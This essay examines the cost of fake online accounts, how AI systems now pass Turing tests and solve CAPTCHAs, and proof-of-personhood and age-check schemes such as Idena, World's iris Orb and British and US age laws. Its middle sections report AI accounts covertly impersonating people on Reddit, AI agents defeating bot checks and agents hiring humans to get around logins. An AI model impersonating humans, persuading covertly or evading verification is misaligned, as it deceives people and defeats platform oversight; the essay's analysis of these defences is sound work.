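Reddit wants to know whether a person is behind an account because software can now run a convincing account for very little money. For some purposes, fake people were already cheap before AI could do this. The US government's 2017 consultation on repealing net neutrality rules drew more than 22 million comments, and in 2021 New York's attorney general traced most of the fake ones to two sources. A broadband industry group had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated 8.5 million fake comments, at about 50 cents each. Its contractors had signed many of them with real people's names without their consent. A 19-year-old student who opposed the repeal had used software to send another 7.7 million under invented names.

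Nobody replied to these comments, so the fake people never had to hold a conversation. Anyone who wanted them to do so had to hire staff. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg whose workers posed as Americans online, employed hundreds of people. It was part of a wider campaign that also targeted Russians and, according to a 2018 US indictment, had a budget of more than $1.25 million a month by September 2016. Adler and colleagues argue that this reliance on human labour limited the scale and quality of online deception.

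Likes and followers don't require conversation either. In 2019 NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Latvia that works with NATO, paid €300 for 3,530 comments, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 5,100 followers. They came from 18,739 accounts, and four-fifths were still online four weeks later. When the centre repeated the test in late 2025, €252 bought about 99,000 comments, likes, shares and views from 30,011 accounts (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, 2026).

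That works out at about €2.50 per thousand, down from €5.50 in 2019, even though comments, which cost much more than likes, made up a larger share of the later order. The comparison is rough because the two orders covered different platforms and services. It also doesn't show that AI caused the fall, since a simple program can click "like" without AI.

### The price of a phone-verified account

Most large platforms text a code to a new user's phone before opening an account. Sellers get around this with "SIM farms", banks of thousands of SIM cards that receive codes for customers who want accounts in bulk. Researchers at the University of Cambridge keep an index of the sellers' prices for more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia, according to the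 university's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

These are advertised prices. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology* explains that the researchers weight them by how many verifications each seller has available. A working account can cost more because some codes fail. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, codes from one big seller worked 21% of the time and codes from another worked more than 90% of the time. If a buyer paid 26 cents for every attempt and 21% succeeded, each working account would cost about $1.24.

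The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that make buyers show photo ID, and suggests that regulating SIM cards elsewhere could discourage manipulation. This may be right, but two countries aren't enough to separate the effect of ID rules from that of expensive SIM cards. An ID rule also burdens everyone who wants a phone line, as it does in South Korea, including people who will never open a fake account.

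An ID rule for SIM cards also protects some platforms much better than others. Someone targeting Japanese Facebook users can open accounts with British numbers for about a fiftieth of the price, and most readers won't notice. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so a foreign number is more likely to look suspicious. This may be why, as The Jerusalem Post reports, a US number costs about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X. The Cambridge researchers also found that prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram in the 30 days before 61 national elections. They think influence campaigns were buying local numbers. They found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram.

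These prices depend mainly on the cost of SIM cards and on how well each platform detects fake sign-ups, and AI has little to do with any of them. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues wrote a program to open accounts automatically. It worked on TikTok, YouTube, X and Instagram, but Facebook and Bluesky suspended the new accounts immediately. X and Instagram typically also required a CAPTCHA, which an outside service could solve.

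### What a CAPTCHA adds

A CAPTCHA adds very little to the price of an account. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) lists seven solving services that charge between $0.10 and $5 per thousand CAPTCHAs, roughly the same as in 2010. Such services now combine human workers with AI. In the paper's tests, the services got past puzzle-based checks every time.

General-purpose AI agents can also solve many puzzles without a specialist service. *HLL* (Song, Su et al., 2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of puzzle, and the best model solved 90%. When the clicks and drags also had to be consistent with someone working out the answer, the best score was 45%, and the model that had solved 90% scored about 24%. Those models date from early 2026, and companies have since released much stronger ones, so today's agents may do better.

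*Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) also found that people and AI agents did equally well on two kinds of CAPTCHA, but the order and pattern of their clicks still distinguished them. To use this difference, a site has to record how visitors behave as well as whether they answer correctly.

Many sites already watch their visitors instead of giving them puzzles. Ousat and colleagues checked the front pages of about 350,000 popular sites and found one of four major bot checks on about 36,000. Two-thirds of those used reCAPTCHA v3, a Google system that shows no puzzle and gives each visitor a score between 0 and 1. The solving services passed it only 23% of the time on average. But the researchers got AI agents past it in some set-ups, so the low rate is due more to how weak those services are than to how strong the check is.

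### Fake people who can talk

AI has made the biggest difference to conversation, which once required a large staff. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), participants chatted for five minutes with either a person or a machine and then said which they thought it was. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, and real people 67% of the time.

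The two researchers published a harder version of the test in May 2026. Each judge chatted with a person and a model at the same time and had to pick the human, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to act like an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Without that persona, they picked it 36% of the time. In a later test with 15 minutes to talk, judges picked GPT-5 59% of the time.

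An attacker can easily give a model a character to play, since instructions written once can run thousands of accounts. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won because they made mistakes as a person would, so spelling errors and gaps in knowledge are no longer good signs of a human author.

The 73% figure also means that judges rejected the real person 73% of the time. On a forum, that person might be a newcomer whom other members call a bot. But these were short chats between strangers, so they don't show that a model could keep up a false identity for a year among people who know one another. Students from the same university were slightly better judges than people recruited online, possibly because they could ask about the campus. A small forum with a shared history may have some of the same protection.

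The number of synthetic accounts is hard to estimate. Porcelli cites an estimate from Thales, a security company, that more than 53% of web traffic in 2025 was automated. On Cloudflare's network, which protects and speeds up websites, people made 47% of requests for web pages, while bots other than AI crawlers made 44%. Both companies sell protection against bots. Their figures also include search engines and other programs that fetch pages without impersonating anyone, so they don't measure the share of commenters who are fake.

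In its annual report for 2023, Meta estimated that duplicate accounts made up about 10% of monthly active users and false accounts about 4%. A duplicate may just be a person's second account, and neither figure shows how many accounts AI runs. The Cambridge researchers mention one confirmed case, a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used AI to hold automated conversations.

### How much harm they do

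From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. The accounts wrote more than 1,700 comments, sometimes posing as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that these comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. After the forum's moderators exposed the experiment and Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers agreed not to publish.

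Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. A chatbot covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of about one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

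The trial is much better evidence of a change in opinion than the Zurich study, because it measured people's views directly. The Zurich team counted "deltas", which forum members award to comments that have changed their view. People post there because they are willing to be persuaded, and a delta may mean only that someone found a point interesting. But the trial tested covert persuasion by a chatbot more than impersonation of a person. Its users weren't reading what looked like a fellow forum member's experience, which may be more convincing.

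The two results are easier to reconcile if AI persuades best when people are paying attention to an argument. Members of r/changemyview had asked for arguments, and the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot had in effect done the same. An occasional slanted remark is easy to ignore, which is a reason to doubt that covert AI accounts are changing the politics of whole countries.

Both experiments paired each person with one chatbot, so they couldn't measure the effect of a Sybil attack, which uses a crowd of fake people. The senders of the net neutrality comments wanted officials to believe that millions of people already agreed with them, and didn't need to persuade other commenters. Fake accounts can also push a link up a page ranked by votes, or make an unpopular view look normal, without changing the mind of anyone who argues with them.

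Most fake engagement for sale isn't political. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues looked at what else their purchased accounts were promoting and found mainly cryptocurrency scams and commercial products, though the political share was growing. They also bought ready-made advertising accounts, and for €130 their advertisements received 206,234 views. A scam can profit from very few of those viewers, so it depends less than a political campaign does on how persuasive the average message is.

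Fraud losses are large, but it is unclear how much AI contributed to them. Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to the US Federal Trade Commission, including $2.95 billion to scammers posing as someone else, such as an official, a company or a relative. These totals cover phone calls and letters as well as online accounts. They don't separate scams that used AI from the rest, and they leave out unreported losses.

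Some impersonation would get past a check that users are human. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with AI-made likenesses of colleagues. The fraudsters were real people and could have passed such a check, so the employee needed to know whether those particular colleagues were on the call.

Distrust also harms people who have never met a scammer. Porcelli cites a survey across 48 countries and territories in which 62% of people were concerned about telling real from fake online, and a study in which 4,600 people could not tell which personal profiles a language model had written. Someone who can't tell the difference may reasonably ignore a stranger's request for help, even when it is genuine.

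### Who already pays for weak defences

When sites make their puzzles harder to keep out better AI, they also make them harder for people. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) presents puzzles designed to stop AI agents. People with a computing background solved 98.8% of them at the first attempt, in about 31 seconds on average, though one kind took two minutes. Eight people without that background solved 85.2%, which means they failed about 12 times as often. That sample is small, and two of the eight had only primary schooling, but many internet users have no more than that.

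If a site with 10 million members gave each of them one 31-second puzzle, they would spend about 86,000 hours on it in total. An attacker with 10,000 accounts would pay a solving service between $1 and $50, at the prices Ousat and colleagues list for existing puzzles.

Blind people can't solve a picture puzzle. Some sites offer a sound recording instead, which doesn't help someone who is also deaf. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, has warned about this for two decades. Checks that examine how a visitor moves and clicks could create a similar problem, because someone who uses a keyboard or a voice program instead of a mouse, or whose hands shake, won't produce the movements and clicks that a designer expects from a human.

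Invisible scoring spares most people a puzzle, but it favours those Google already has data on. Ousat and colleagues found that an established Google account and a browser with a history strongly affected whether reCAPTCHA accepted a visitor. People who refuse such an account, or clear their browsing data to avoid tracking, therefore risk looking more like a bot. They face extra challenges and may never learn why.

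Tor users also face extra challenges, because many of them share each address and a site may blame them all for one person's spam. Universities, offices and mobile networks can put many people behind one address too. A student on a shared address can usually switch to another connection, but a dissident who needs Tor to hide from a government can't do that safely and may give up on the site.

### When a higher price deters the attacker

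Whether a stricter check is worth these costs depends partly on how much a fake account earns. Suppose an attacker wants to run 10,000 accounts on a site with 10 million honest members, and each account costs 25 cents, about the average price of a US phone verification. The site then introduces a check that raises the price to $25, and 2% of honest members can't or won't pass it. The $25 is an assumption, but Porcelli cites research on a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks such as getting around login checks, for a median of $25.

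The attacker's cost rises from $2,500 to $250,000, and the site loses 200,000 honest members regardless of what the attacker does. The attacker's decision depends on how much money the accounts bring in. The table shows that amount for one year, assuming the site removes none of the accounts.

| Yearly income per fake account | Profit at 25 cents each | Profit at $25 each | Effect of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
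| 10 cents | −$1,500 | −$249,000 | Removes only honest members, since the attack never paid |
| $1 | $7,500 | −$240,000 | Stops the attack and removes 200,000 honest members |
| $100 | $997,500 | $750,000 | Removes 200,000 honest members while the attack continues |

The check deters an attacker only when an account earns more than the old price of $0.25 but less than the new price of $25. Link spammers like those who troubled Digg may well fall in that range, because each account adds little to a website's search ranking. A successful romance scammer probably earns far more than $25 per account. A government trying to influence an election may not need to make a profit, but a fixed budget would still limit it. With $2,500, it could buy 10,000 accounts at the old price but only 100 at the new one.

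Even when the check works, the site loses 20 honest members for each fake account it keeps out, so the check is worthwhile only if a fake account does more than 20 times as much harm as excluding an honest member. This is quite possible on a site that ranks posts by votes. The 10,000 fake accounts make up only about 0.1% of the membership, but if a popular post usually gets 500 votes, their owner can choose what everyone else sees. On a site where people mostly talk to friends, the fake accounts may do little damage, and losing 200,000 honest members would be much worse.

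A high price is more effective if the site also keeps finding and removing fake accounts. In the late 2025 test, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that platforms removed an average of 50.4% of the purchased accounts within five weeks, up from about 13% in 2024. X removed 82% and TikTok 4%. An attacker who loses half of 10,000 accounts every five weeks has to buy 5,000 replacements about ten times a year. The replacements add $12,500 a year at 25 cents each and $1.25 million at $25. At $25, even the attacker who earns $100 per account would lose about $500,000 in the first year.

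The site could also challenge only suspicious accounts, as Reddit does. If its software flags 90% of the fakes and 1% of honest members, it challenges 100,000 honest people. If 2% of them fail or refuse, it loses 2,000 members, compared with 200,000 if it checked everyone. The 2% is probably too low, because people who use Tor or share an address are more likely to look suspicious, and some of them have good reasons to refuse. If 20% refused, the site would lose 20,000 members, still far fewer than if it checked everyone, but they would include a large share of the people who most need anonymity.

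Maleki, Sainz and Legarda (2026), in *Human Challenge Oracle*, suggest another way to raise the price: making each account holder repeatedly pass short new challenges. They assume that one person can complete at most τ challenges in a given period, so an attacker who employs *m* people can keep at most *m* × τ accounts active. If a worker could complete 50 challenges in each period, 10,000 accounts would need 200 workers, and the attacker would have to keep paying them for as long as the accounts ran. With a one-time check, an attacker pays only once and can spread that cost over years of use.

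Honest members would have to keep passing the challenges too. If each member faced one ten-second challenge a day, 10 million members would together spend nearly 28,000 hours a day on them. The proposal also depends on challenges that people can solve within seconds and AI can't. Maleki and colleagues treat the existence of such challenges as an assumption that progress in AI could undermine. A check that each person passes only once would spare members most of this work, but it would have to recognise anyone who tried to pass it again.

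## Proving each person is unique: iris scans and human tests, 2018–2026

To detect people who enrol twice, a system has to keep some record of everyone already enrolled. A state can use its population register, but no register covers all the members of an international website. World, an identity project formerly called Worldcoin, scans people's irises instead. In its early white paper, reproduced in WorldDAO's *Solving PoP at Scale*, World argued that comparing identity documents from many countries would not work. People move house and receive new documents with new numbers, so the system would enrol some people twice and reject others who had never enrolled. World was promoting its own alternative, but the difficulty is real, and a document check would also exclude everyone without papers.

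Other designers have tried gatherings, personal recommendations and timed tests. Like World, they want to count people without learning their names.

### Meetings and vouching

Nobody can be in two places at once, so organisers can limit each person to one token by holding gatherings in many towns at the same hour. They close the doors and give each person a token on the way out. Somebody who wants ten tokens has to bring nine other people. Nobody has to show a document, and the organisers don't need to remember anyone's face. The tokens have to expire, because otherwise people could collect another at every gathering. Outsiders have to watch the organisers, who could hand out spare tokens or invent a gathering.

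Users have to take the time to travel and attend in person, which would be hardest for carers, shift workers and people who can't leave home. A dissident would have to turn up at an advertised place and time, where the police could photograph everyone who came.

Vouching takes less time. BrightID, one of the services Maleki and colleagues compare with their own proposal, relies on members who vouch for one another. SybilGuard, an academic design Porcelli discusses, uses a map of who trusts whom. An attacker can create any number of fake members, but only so many honest people will vouch for them, so the fakes form a cluster with few links to everyone else. The system can then limit how many members it accepts through those links.

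Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, review methods like these, which depend on people's judgement of one another. They point out that most systems that let people hold their own credentials still need a trusted third party to sign those credentials. Vouching removes the need for that third party, but a refugee may not know any member who could vouch for them. Police could also use the map of connections to trace other activists from one they already know. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) note in *Compressed to 0* that AI fakes can fool people who vouch for somebody they have met only on a screen.

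### Idena's simultaneous tests

Idena, a blockchain network that opened in August 2019, moved the gathering online. Newcomers needed an invitation. Every one to three weeks, all members logged in at the same moment and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed a set of pictures in two orders, only one of which formed a story. Members made the puzzles themselves, and the network accepted an answer as correct if about two-thirds of them agreed on it. Because everyone took the test at once, it was hard for one person to pass it for several accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate from anecdotes that a few quick people could pass it for two accounts or, very rarely, three.

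Bots failed these puzzles throughout the study, which ended in May 2022. AI has improved so much since then that this result is no guide to whether bots would fail such puzzles now.

Idena paid members in its own cryptocurrency for passing the tests and running its software. To stop people from selling their accounts, it locked up a fifth of what each account earned. Anyone who knew the account's secret key could withdraw this money, which closed the account, so a buyer risked the seller doing this right after the sale. The buyer would also have to solve new puzzles every few weeks.

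Operators got around both obstacles by hiring people to take the tests and keeping the keys themselves. In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people who would take the tests for payment in local currency, or find others who would. Some operators altered Idena's software so that the people taking the tests never saw the keys.

The median reward was $14 per round, for about 15 minutes' work. At the median local wage, 15 minutes of work cost 18 cents in Indonesia and about 55 cents in Russia, the two countries where the researchers confirmed the practice. An operator who paid those wages would have kept more than $13 of every $14, before other costs.

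In March 2021 Idena began letting operators manage many accounts openly as a single pool, partly to make hidden pools visible. This also made pools cheaper to run. Accounts that people ran by themselves fell from 62% of the network in June 2021 to 27% in May 2022, while pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% to 61%.

Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that ever held more than 100 accounts. In every pool, they found accounts making the same transactions simultaneously or one after another, and money flowing from the accounts to the operator. This suggested that one party held the keys to each pool's accounts. Payments between pools showed that some had the same owner, which left 23 distinct entities. By May 2022, these entities controlled at least about 40% of all accounts and the distribution of almost half the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of all accounts.

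The transactions are good evidence of central control, but they don't show what the people taking the tests knew or had agreed to. Some may have been willing to let someone else handle the technical work. The researchers doubt that many were, because thousands of informed customers would have produced at least a few public complaints and some advertising. This argument from silence is weaker than the evidence about the keys. In at least one case consent was doubtful, because an Egyptian operator's video showed children taking the tests. It is unclear whether they were paid or thought it was a game. Nikulin founded Idena and, like Berman, holds its tokens, but the findings are unfavorable to Idena.

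The operators gained money but little voting power, because each pool had one vote however many accounts it held. The large pools had 61% of the accounts but about 2.4% of the votes. A forum that counted one vote per account would not have had this protection.

### How World enrols a person

World scans people's irises so that they don't need to keep taking tests. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded it, and the company Tools for Humanity develops it. WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, which reproduces another part of the white paper, explains how the system recognises an eye. The description of enrolment below also draws on later accounts for details of the device and the credential.

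1. A person stands in front of an Orb, a sphere about the size of a football, which photographs their face and both irises.
2. Software finds the iris in each picture and sets aside eyelashes and eyelids. It rejects pictures that are blurred or show too little of the iris.
3. The software unrolls the ring-shaped iris into a rectangle and runs filters across it that respond to lines and edges. At each point on a grid it records two bits, each a 0 or a 1. This produces an iris code of more than 10,000 bits.
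4. The system compares the new code with every earlier one and calculates the share of bits that differ. Two pictures of the same eye usually differ in less than 30% of their bits, while codes from different eyes differ in about 45% even at their best alignment. A threshold between those figures separates a match from a non-match.
5. If the system finds no match, the person receives a World ID on their phone. They can later use a zero-knowledge proof to show a site that they are a verified person it has not yet counted.

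World has changed how it stores iris codes. Tools for Humanity originally compared the codes on its own server, according to WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*. World later worked with TACEO, a team of cryptography engineers, on a system that splits each code into encrypted pieces held by different organisations. Together, the organisations can check whether two codes match without seeing either one. Crowdfund Insider's *Worldcoin Foundation Introduces SMPC System, Deletes Old Iris Codes* reports that World then deleted its old collection. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* quotes a statement from World that the Orb sends its encrypted data to the person's phone and then permanently deletes its own copy.

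Splitting the iris codes among several organisations is much safer than keeping them in a single file, because a thief who breaks into one organisation gets nothing usable. But the organisations have to keep their pieces so that World can recognise a person who comes back. If enough of them colluded, or courts ordered them to combine their pieces, they could reconstruct the codes. Somebody with a good picture of a dissident's iris could then find out whether that person had enrolled. People also can't change their irises after a leak, as they could a password.

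### How often World refuses an honest newcomer

World can wrongly match a newcomer with someone already enrolled and turn the newcomer away, or it can fail to recognise a person who has come back for a second World ID.

Wrongful refusals become more likely as the system grows, because each newcomer's code has to differ from more earlier codes. If *p* is the chance that two different people match and *N* people have enrolled, the chance of a wrongful refusal is

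1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ N × p

when N × p is small. World's published rate is one false match in 40 trillion comparisons, and by its own count it has verified about 18 million people. The next honest newcomer's chance of refusal is therefore 18 million divided by 40 trillion, or about 1 in 2.2 million. Adding up the chances for everyone who has enrolled gives about N² × p / 2 refusals.

| People enrolled | Chance that the next honest newcomer is refused | Expected wrongful refusals so far |
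|---|---|---|
| 18 million | 1 in 2.2 million | 4 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 40,000 | 12,500 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 5,000 | 800,000 |

At today's size the problem is tiny if World's rate of 1 in 40 trillion is right, but that rate is hard to confirm. World tested its software on 2.5 million pairs of iris pictures from 303 people and found no errors. By a standard statistical rule, no errors in 2.5 million independent comparisons would allow a true rate as high as about 1 in 800,000 for a single eye. Pairs from only 303 people aren't independent, so the true rate could be even higher. World's figure must therefore depend on extrapolation.

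The white paper also explains why World needs to compare both eyes. John Daugman, who invented iris codes, reported a false-match rate of about 1 in 9 million for a single eye. At that rate, a system with 18 million members that refused anyone who matched on either eye would turn away about 98% of honest newcomers. Refusing only people who match on both eyes reduces that share to about 1 in 4.6 million, assuming errors in the two eyes are independent.

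But the stricter rule also helps cheats, who get a second World ID if the system fails to recognise just one of their eyes. At the error rates of the three systems in the white paper, that would happen by accident in between 1 in 3,600 and 1 in 11 attempts. This chance doesn't grow with the number of people enrolled. Cheats may also try to fool the device, and Ohlhaver and colleagues cite World's own warning that determined attackers would probably succeed.

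In the University of Cambridge paper *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches*, Daugman objects to multiplying a fixed error rate by the size of a database, because an operator can tighten the threshold as the database grows. Lowering the threshold by one percentage point makes false matches nearly ten times rarer. World could therefore keep the numbers in the later rows of the table much lower, although a tighter threshold would let more returning people through.

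This arithmetic leaves out people whose irises the Orb can't photograph clearly, because they never reach the comparison. Forrester notes that eye disorders may make iris recognition less accurate. Anyone the system wrongly matches to an earlier person would also have trouble appealing, because World doesn't record names and can't easily check that the two are different people.

### Paying people to enrol

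Worldcoin offered its own cryptocurrency, WLD, to anyone who let an Orb scan their eyes. Such payments are most tempting to people with little money, and several authorities concluded that they had made people's consent invalid. In January 2025, Brazil's data-protection authority barred payments for scans. Kenya's High Court ruled in May 2025 that the project had obtained consent by offering WLD, and ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected in the country. In October 2025, the Philippines' privacy commission ordered the project to stop because it considered the tokens an "undue influence". *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes the Kenyan and Philippine decisions.

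In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered the project to stop scanning people, calling the face and iris pictures "unnecessary and excessive". That objection would apply even if nobody received a token. Spain and Portugal had temporarily halted the scans two months earlier, and Indonesia suspended the project in May 2025.

World's redesign of its storage partly answers Hong Kong's objection, because the company no longer needs to hold anyone's photographs, though the Orb still has to take them. Tiago Sada, World's chief product officer, says in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) that people don't have to give their photo to Altman or anyone else at World, and that everything is "open source and auditable". Publishing the code lets experts look for flaws, but a person standing in front of an Orb still has to trust that the device runs that code. Safer storage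 also doesn't address the complaint from Kenya and the Philippines that people had consented for the money.

The payments have also turned out badly for anyone who kept them. By October 2026, WLD had lost about 95% of its peak value.

### Renting out a World ID

World has some protection against the kind of renting that spread through Idena. Face Auth, which World began piloting in September 2024, compares a live selfie with the Orb's picture of the person, which stays on their phone. Somebody who buys a phone with a World ID on it can't pass this check with their own face, but they could pay the seller to pass it for each use. When Idena required people to come back every few weeks, the operators renting their accounts paid them each time.

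One of World's newer products could make it easier to rent out a World ID. *World launches World ID suite for banks* (Abrams, 2026) reports that World ID for Agents lets a person pass their proofs to an AI agent, which can then present them to other services. This helps people who want software to book tickets or fill in forms for them. But a person could also authorise a stranger's agent for a fee, and the proofs would show a site only that a verified human had authorised it.

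Buyers could easily find people willing to do small jobs. AI agents can hire people through the website RentAHuman, and some of the work in this market is getting around login checks. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found 303 open listings there on 20 February 2026, when the site advertised 539,000 registered workers. Many of those workers may never take a job, and several people can be hired through one listing. Still, with nearly 1,800 workers per listing, few can hold out for high pay.

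*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited 779 task listings from late May, almost all from the same site, and found that 30.9% required proof of identity. A dishonest customer could reuse a worker's documents elsewhere, though an honest one may have good reason to ask for them. The audit covered only what the listings asked for, not what workers sent. Both studies are evidence of a market in cheap human help, but neither is evidence of a trade in World IDs.

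Poor people are the most likely to rent out their credentials, because a verified account is worth about the same to an attacker wherever its owner lives, while the price an owner will accept depends on local wages. In the Idena study, the median hourly wage was $0.72 in Indonesia. If people there would lend their verified status for an hour's pay, 10,000 iris-verified accounts would cost an attacker $7,200 before recruitment expenses. That is roughly three times the cost of phone verification for the same number of US accounts, which is about $2,500. Recruiting thousands of people is also much harder than buying thousands of codes.

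Owners may also underestimate the risk of lending a credential, particularly if they don't use the site in question. If the site bans the account, it bans the lender, while the attacker can rent another credential. A lender banned by phone number could get a new number and start again, but a ban tied to an iris lasts longer the better the system is at recognising people.

### Orbs in the office

On 18 October 2026, World launched products for banks and financial firms. The same day, its check for Zoom calls became available to all of Zoom's business customers. The check compares the Orb's picture of a person's face with a live selfie and with frames from the video call. If all three match, a badge appears on that person's video for everyone to see. According to Torpey, one check keeps the badge active for 24 hours, and employers can extend this to 30 days.

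This check can expose impersonators as well as confirm that somebody is human. The fraudsters who posed as an Arup employee's colleagues on a video call would have had no badges, because their own faces would not have matched the ones they showed. The employee would still have had to notice the missing badges and treat them as a reason not to pay, which is hard if honest colleagues often lack badges too. A long extension would also weaken the protection, because somebody who took over a colleague's Zoom account could get the badge with it, unless the system compares the video again on each call.

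World named the investment firms Bain Capital and VanEck Funds among the companies helping to develop the product, but Abrams notes that it didn't name any bank using it. Some early adopters also have a financial interest in its success. Bain Capital's crypto arm bought WLD in 2025 and again in July 2026, in a sale led by Pantera Capital, another development partner. Their adoption is therefore weak evidence that other firms will want the product.

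World offers in its sales material to put an Orb in the office "so that any employee can verify their World ID". Nusca adds that companies can decide when to require the badge and may reserve it for sensitive calls. An employee who doesn't want their eyes scanned might then miss calls that matter for their job.

Employers can require a check like this long before websites can. World has enrolled about 0.2% of the world's population, so a large site that admitted only World's members would lose almost all its users. A firm with 500 employees needs to enrol only those 500 people, who depend on it for their wages. Authorities in Kenya and the Philippines decided that people who were offered tokens could not freely consent. A salary is worth far more than a few tokens, and employees may fear losing it even if the firm calls the scan optional.

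The scan remains voluntary only if people who refuse it can still do the same work. China's rules for its identity service require sites to treat people equally if they verify themselves another way. An employer could do the same by letting colleagues confirm a payment with a call to a number they already know. The call would take a few minutes and would work for employees who have never used an Orb.

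## ID and face checks at scale, 2023–2026: leaks, errors and people without papers

Many people have shown a website their face or passport, usually to prove their age. The *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) from Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, counts more than 69 million completed age checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025. That is nearly four times the number of people World has enrolled, although one person can go through several age checks. Age laws have produced the first mass identity checks on ordinary web users outside countries with real-name rules.

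A check that someone is human could work like an age check. The user photographs their face or a document, sends it to a company they have probably never heard of, and trusts that company to delete it. Age checks are therefore useful evidence about refusals, leaks and exclusion, but the comparison has limits. A company can delete its record of a person as soon as they pass an age check, while a system that allows one account per person has to keep some record, so a check for unique humans would be riskier in that respect. Many age checks also guard pornography, which people may be especially reluctant to connect with their names, so a gardening forum that asked for the same proof might lose fewer visitors.

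### What the common checks collect

A service can estimate a user's age from their face, read it from a document, or ask an organisation that already knows it. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) calls the last method "relation-based". The user logs in to a bank, government service or other organisation that has already identified them, usually from an official document, and that organisation confirms their age.

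Facial age estimation and photo-ID matching are the most common age checks in Britain, and bank checks are among the least used, according to *Online Safety*, a summary of Ofcom's findings by the law firm RPC. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of adult sites in Britain, France, Germany and Italy, found that 8 of 15 age-check operators accepted uploaded documents.

The table shows where the data goes at Yoti, a large age-check company, as Minocha, Sheridan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Papers, Please*.

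| Check | What the user provides | Who else may receive data |
|---|---|---|
| Face estimate | A live selfie | Services that look up the user's network address |
| Document, sometimes with a selfie | Photographs of the ID and the face | Licensing authorities, data brokers and document checkers |
| Credit card | Card details and a postcode | A payment company, the card network and the bank |
| Phone record | Name, birth date, phone number and address | Companies that hold or check phone data |

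A website needs only a yes or no on whether the visitor is above the age limit, and Yoti can send just that, although a site can choose to receive an age in years. A visitor can therefore stay anonymous to the website while giving Yoti a full identity document.

### Age laws in Britain, Australia and the United States

British sites that publish their own pornography have had to check ages since January 2025. Since 25 July, services where users post have also had to use "highly effective" age checks to keep children from seeing pornography and material about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, unless they ban all of it. Asking visitors to state their own age doesn't count. The number of age checks on the services Ofcom studied rose 23-fold compared with the previous six months.

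Ofcom reports that the ten most popular pornography sites in Britain and most of the top 100 now check ages, and that the checks appear to deter some children. But almost half of the pornography services that children visit have no checks. Many sites that introduced checks lost visitors, while some sites without checks gained visitors. Ofcom thinks few children get around the checks, but it relies partly on self-reports, which it warns may be incomplete.

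Some social networks estimate ages from how people use the site, so that adults don't have to show an identity document. Ofcom doubts that this works, and says some systems may have missed large numbers of children. Other networks check people only when they try to open adult material, and leave most of the service open to everyone. Fewer people then have to prove anything, as with Reddit's plan to challenge only suspicious accounts.

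An age limit for a whole social network affects many more people. Australia introduced one for people under 16 in December 2025. The British government announced a similar ban in June 2026 and expects it to take effect in spring 2027. To find users under 16, a network has to judge the age of all its members, including adults who discuss politics under a pseudonym. It may be able to accept an old, busy account as an adult's without asking for proof. A careful dissident is more likely to have a new account with little personal information, which gives the network less evidence of age and makes a request for ID more likely.

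In the United States, 25 states had passed age-check laws by April 2026, covering more than 40% of the population. Most apply to commercial sites where over a third of the content is sexual material "harmful to minors". Mississippi also passed a law for social networks, and Bluesky responded by cutting off everyone in the state, including people who would have been willing to prove their age.

The state laws differ widely in how they treat stored data. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (Liu and Scheffler, 2026) counts 18 states that forbid companies to keep personal information after a check. South Dakota makes keeping or selling it a crime. Virginia doesn't require companies to delete it. Tennessee requires them to keep at least seven years of "anonymized" records and to check visitors again after each 60-minute session.

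### Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton

Under Texas's 2023 law, visitors to a covered site must prove their age with government ID or transaction records, such as those for a job or a mortgage. A site that doesn't comply risks a penalty of up to $10,000 a day, and up to $250,000 more if children get in. The pornography industry's trade association sued, arguing that the law interfered with adults' right to see material that is legal for them.

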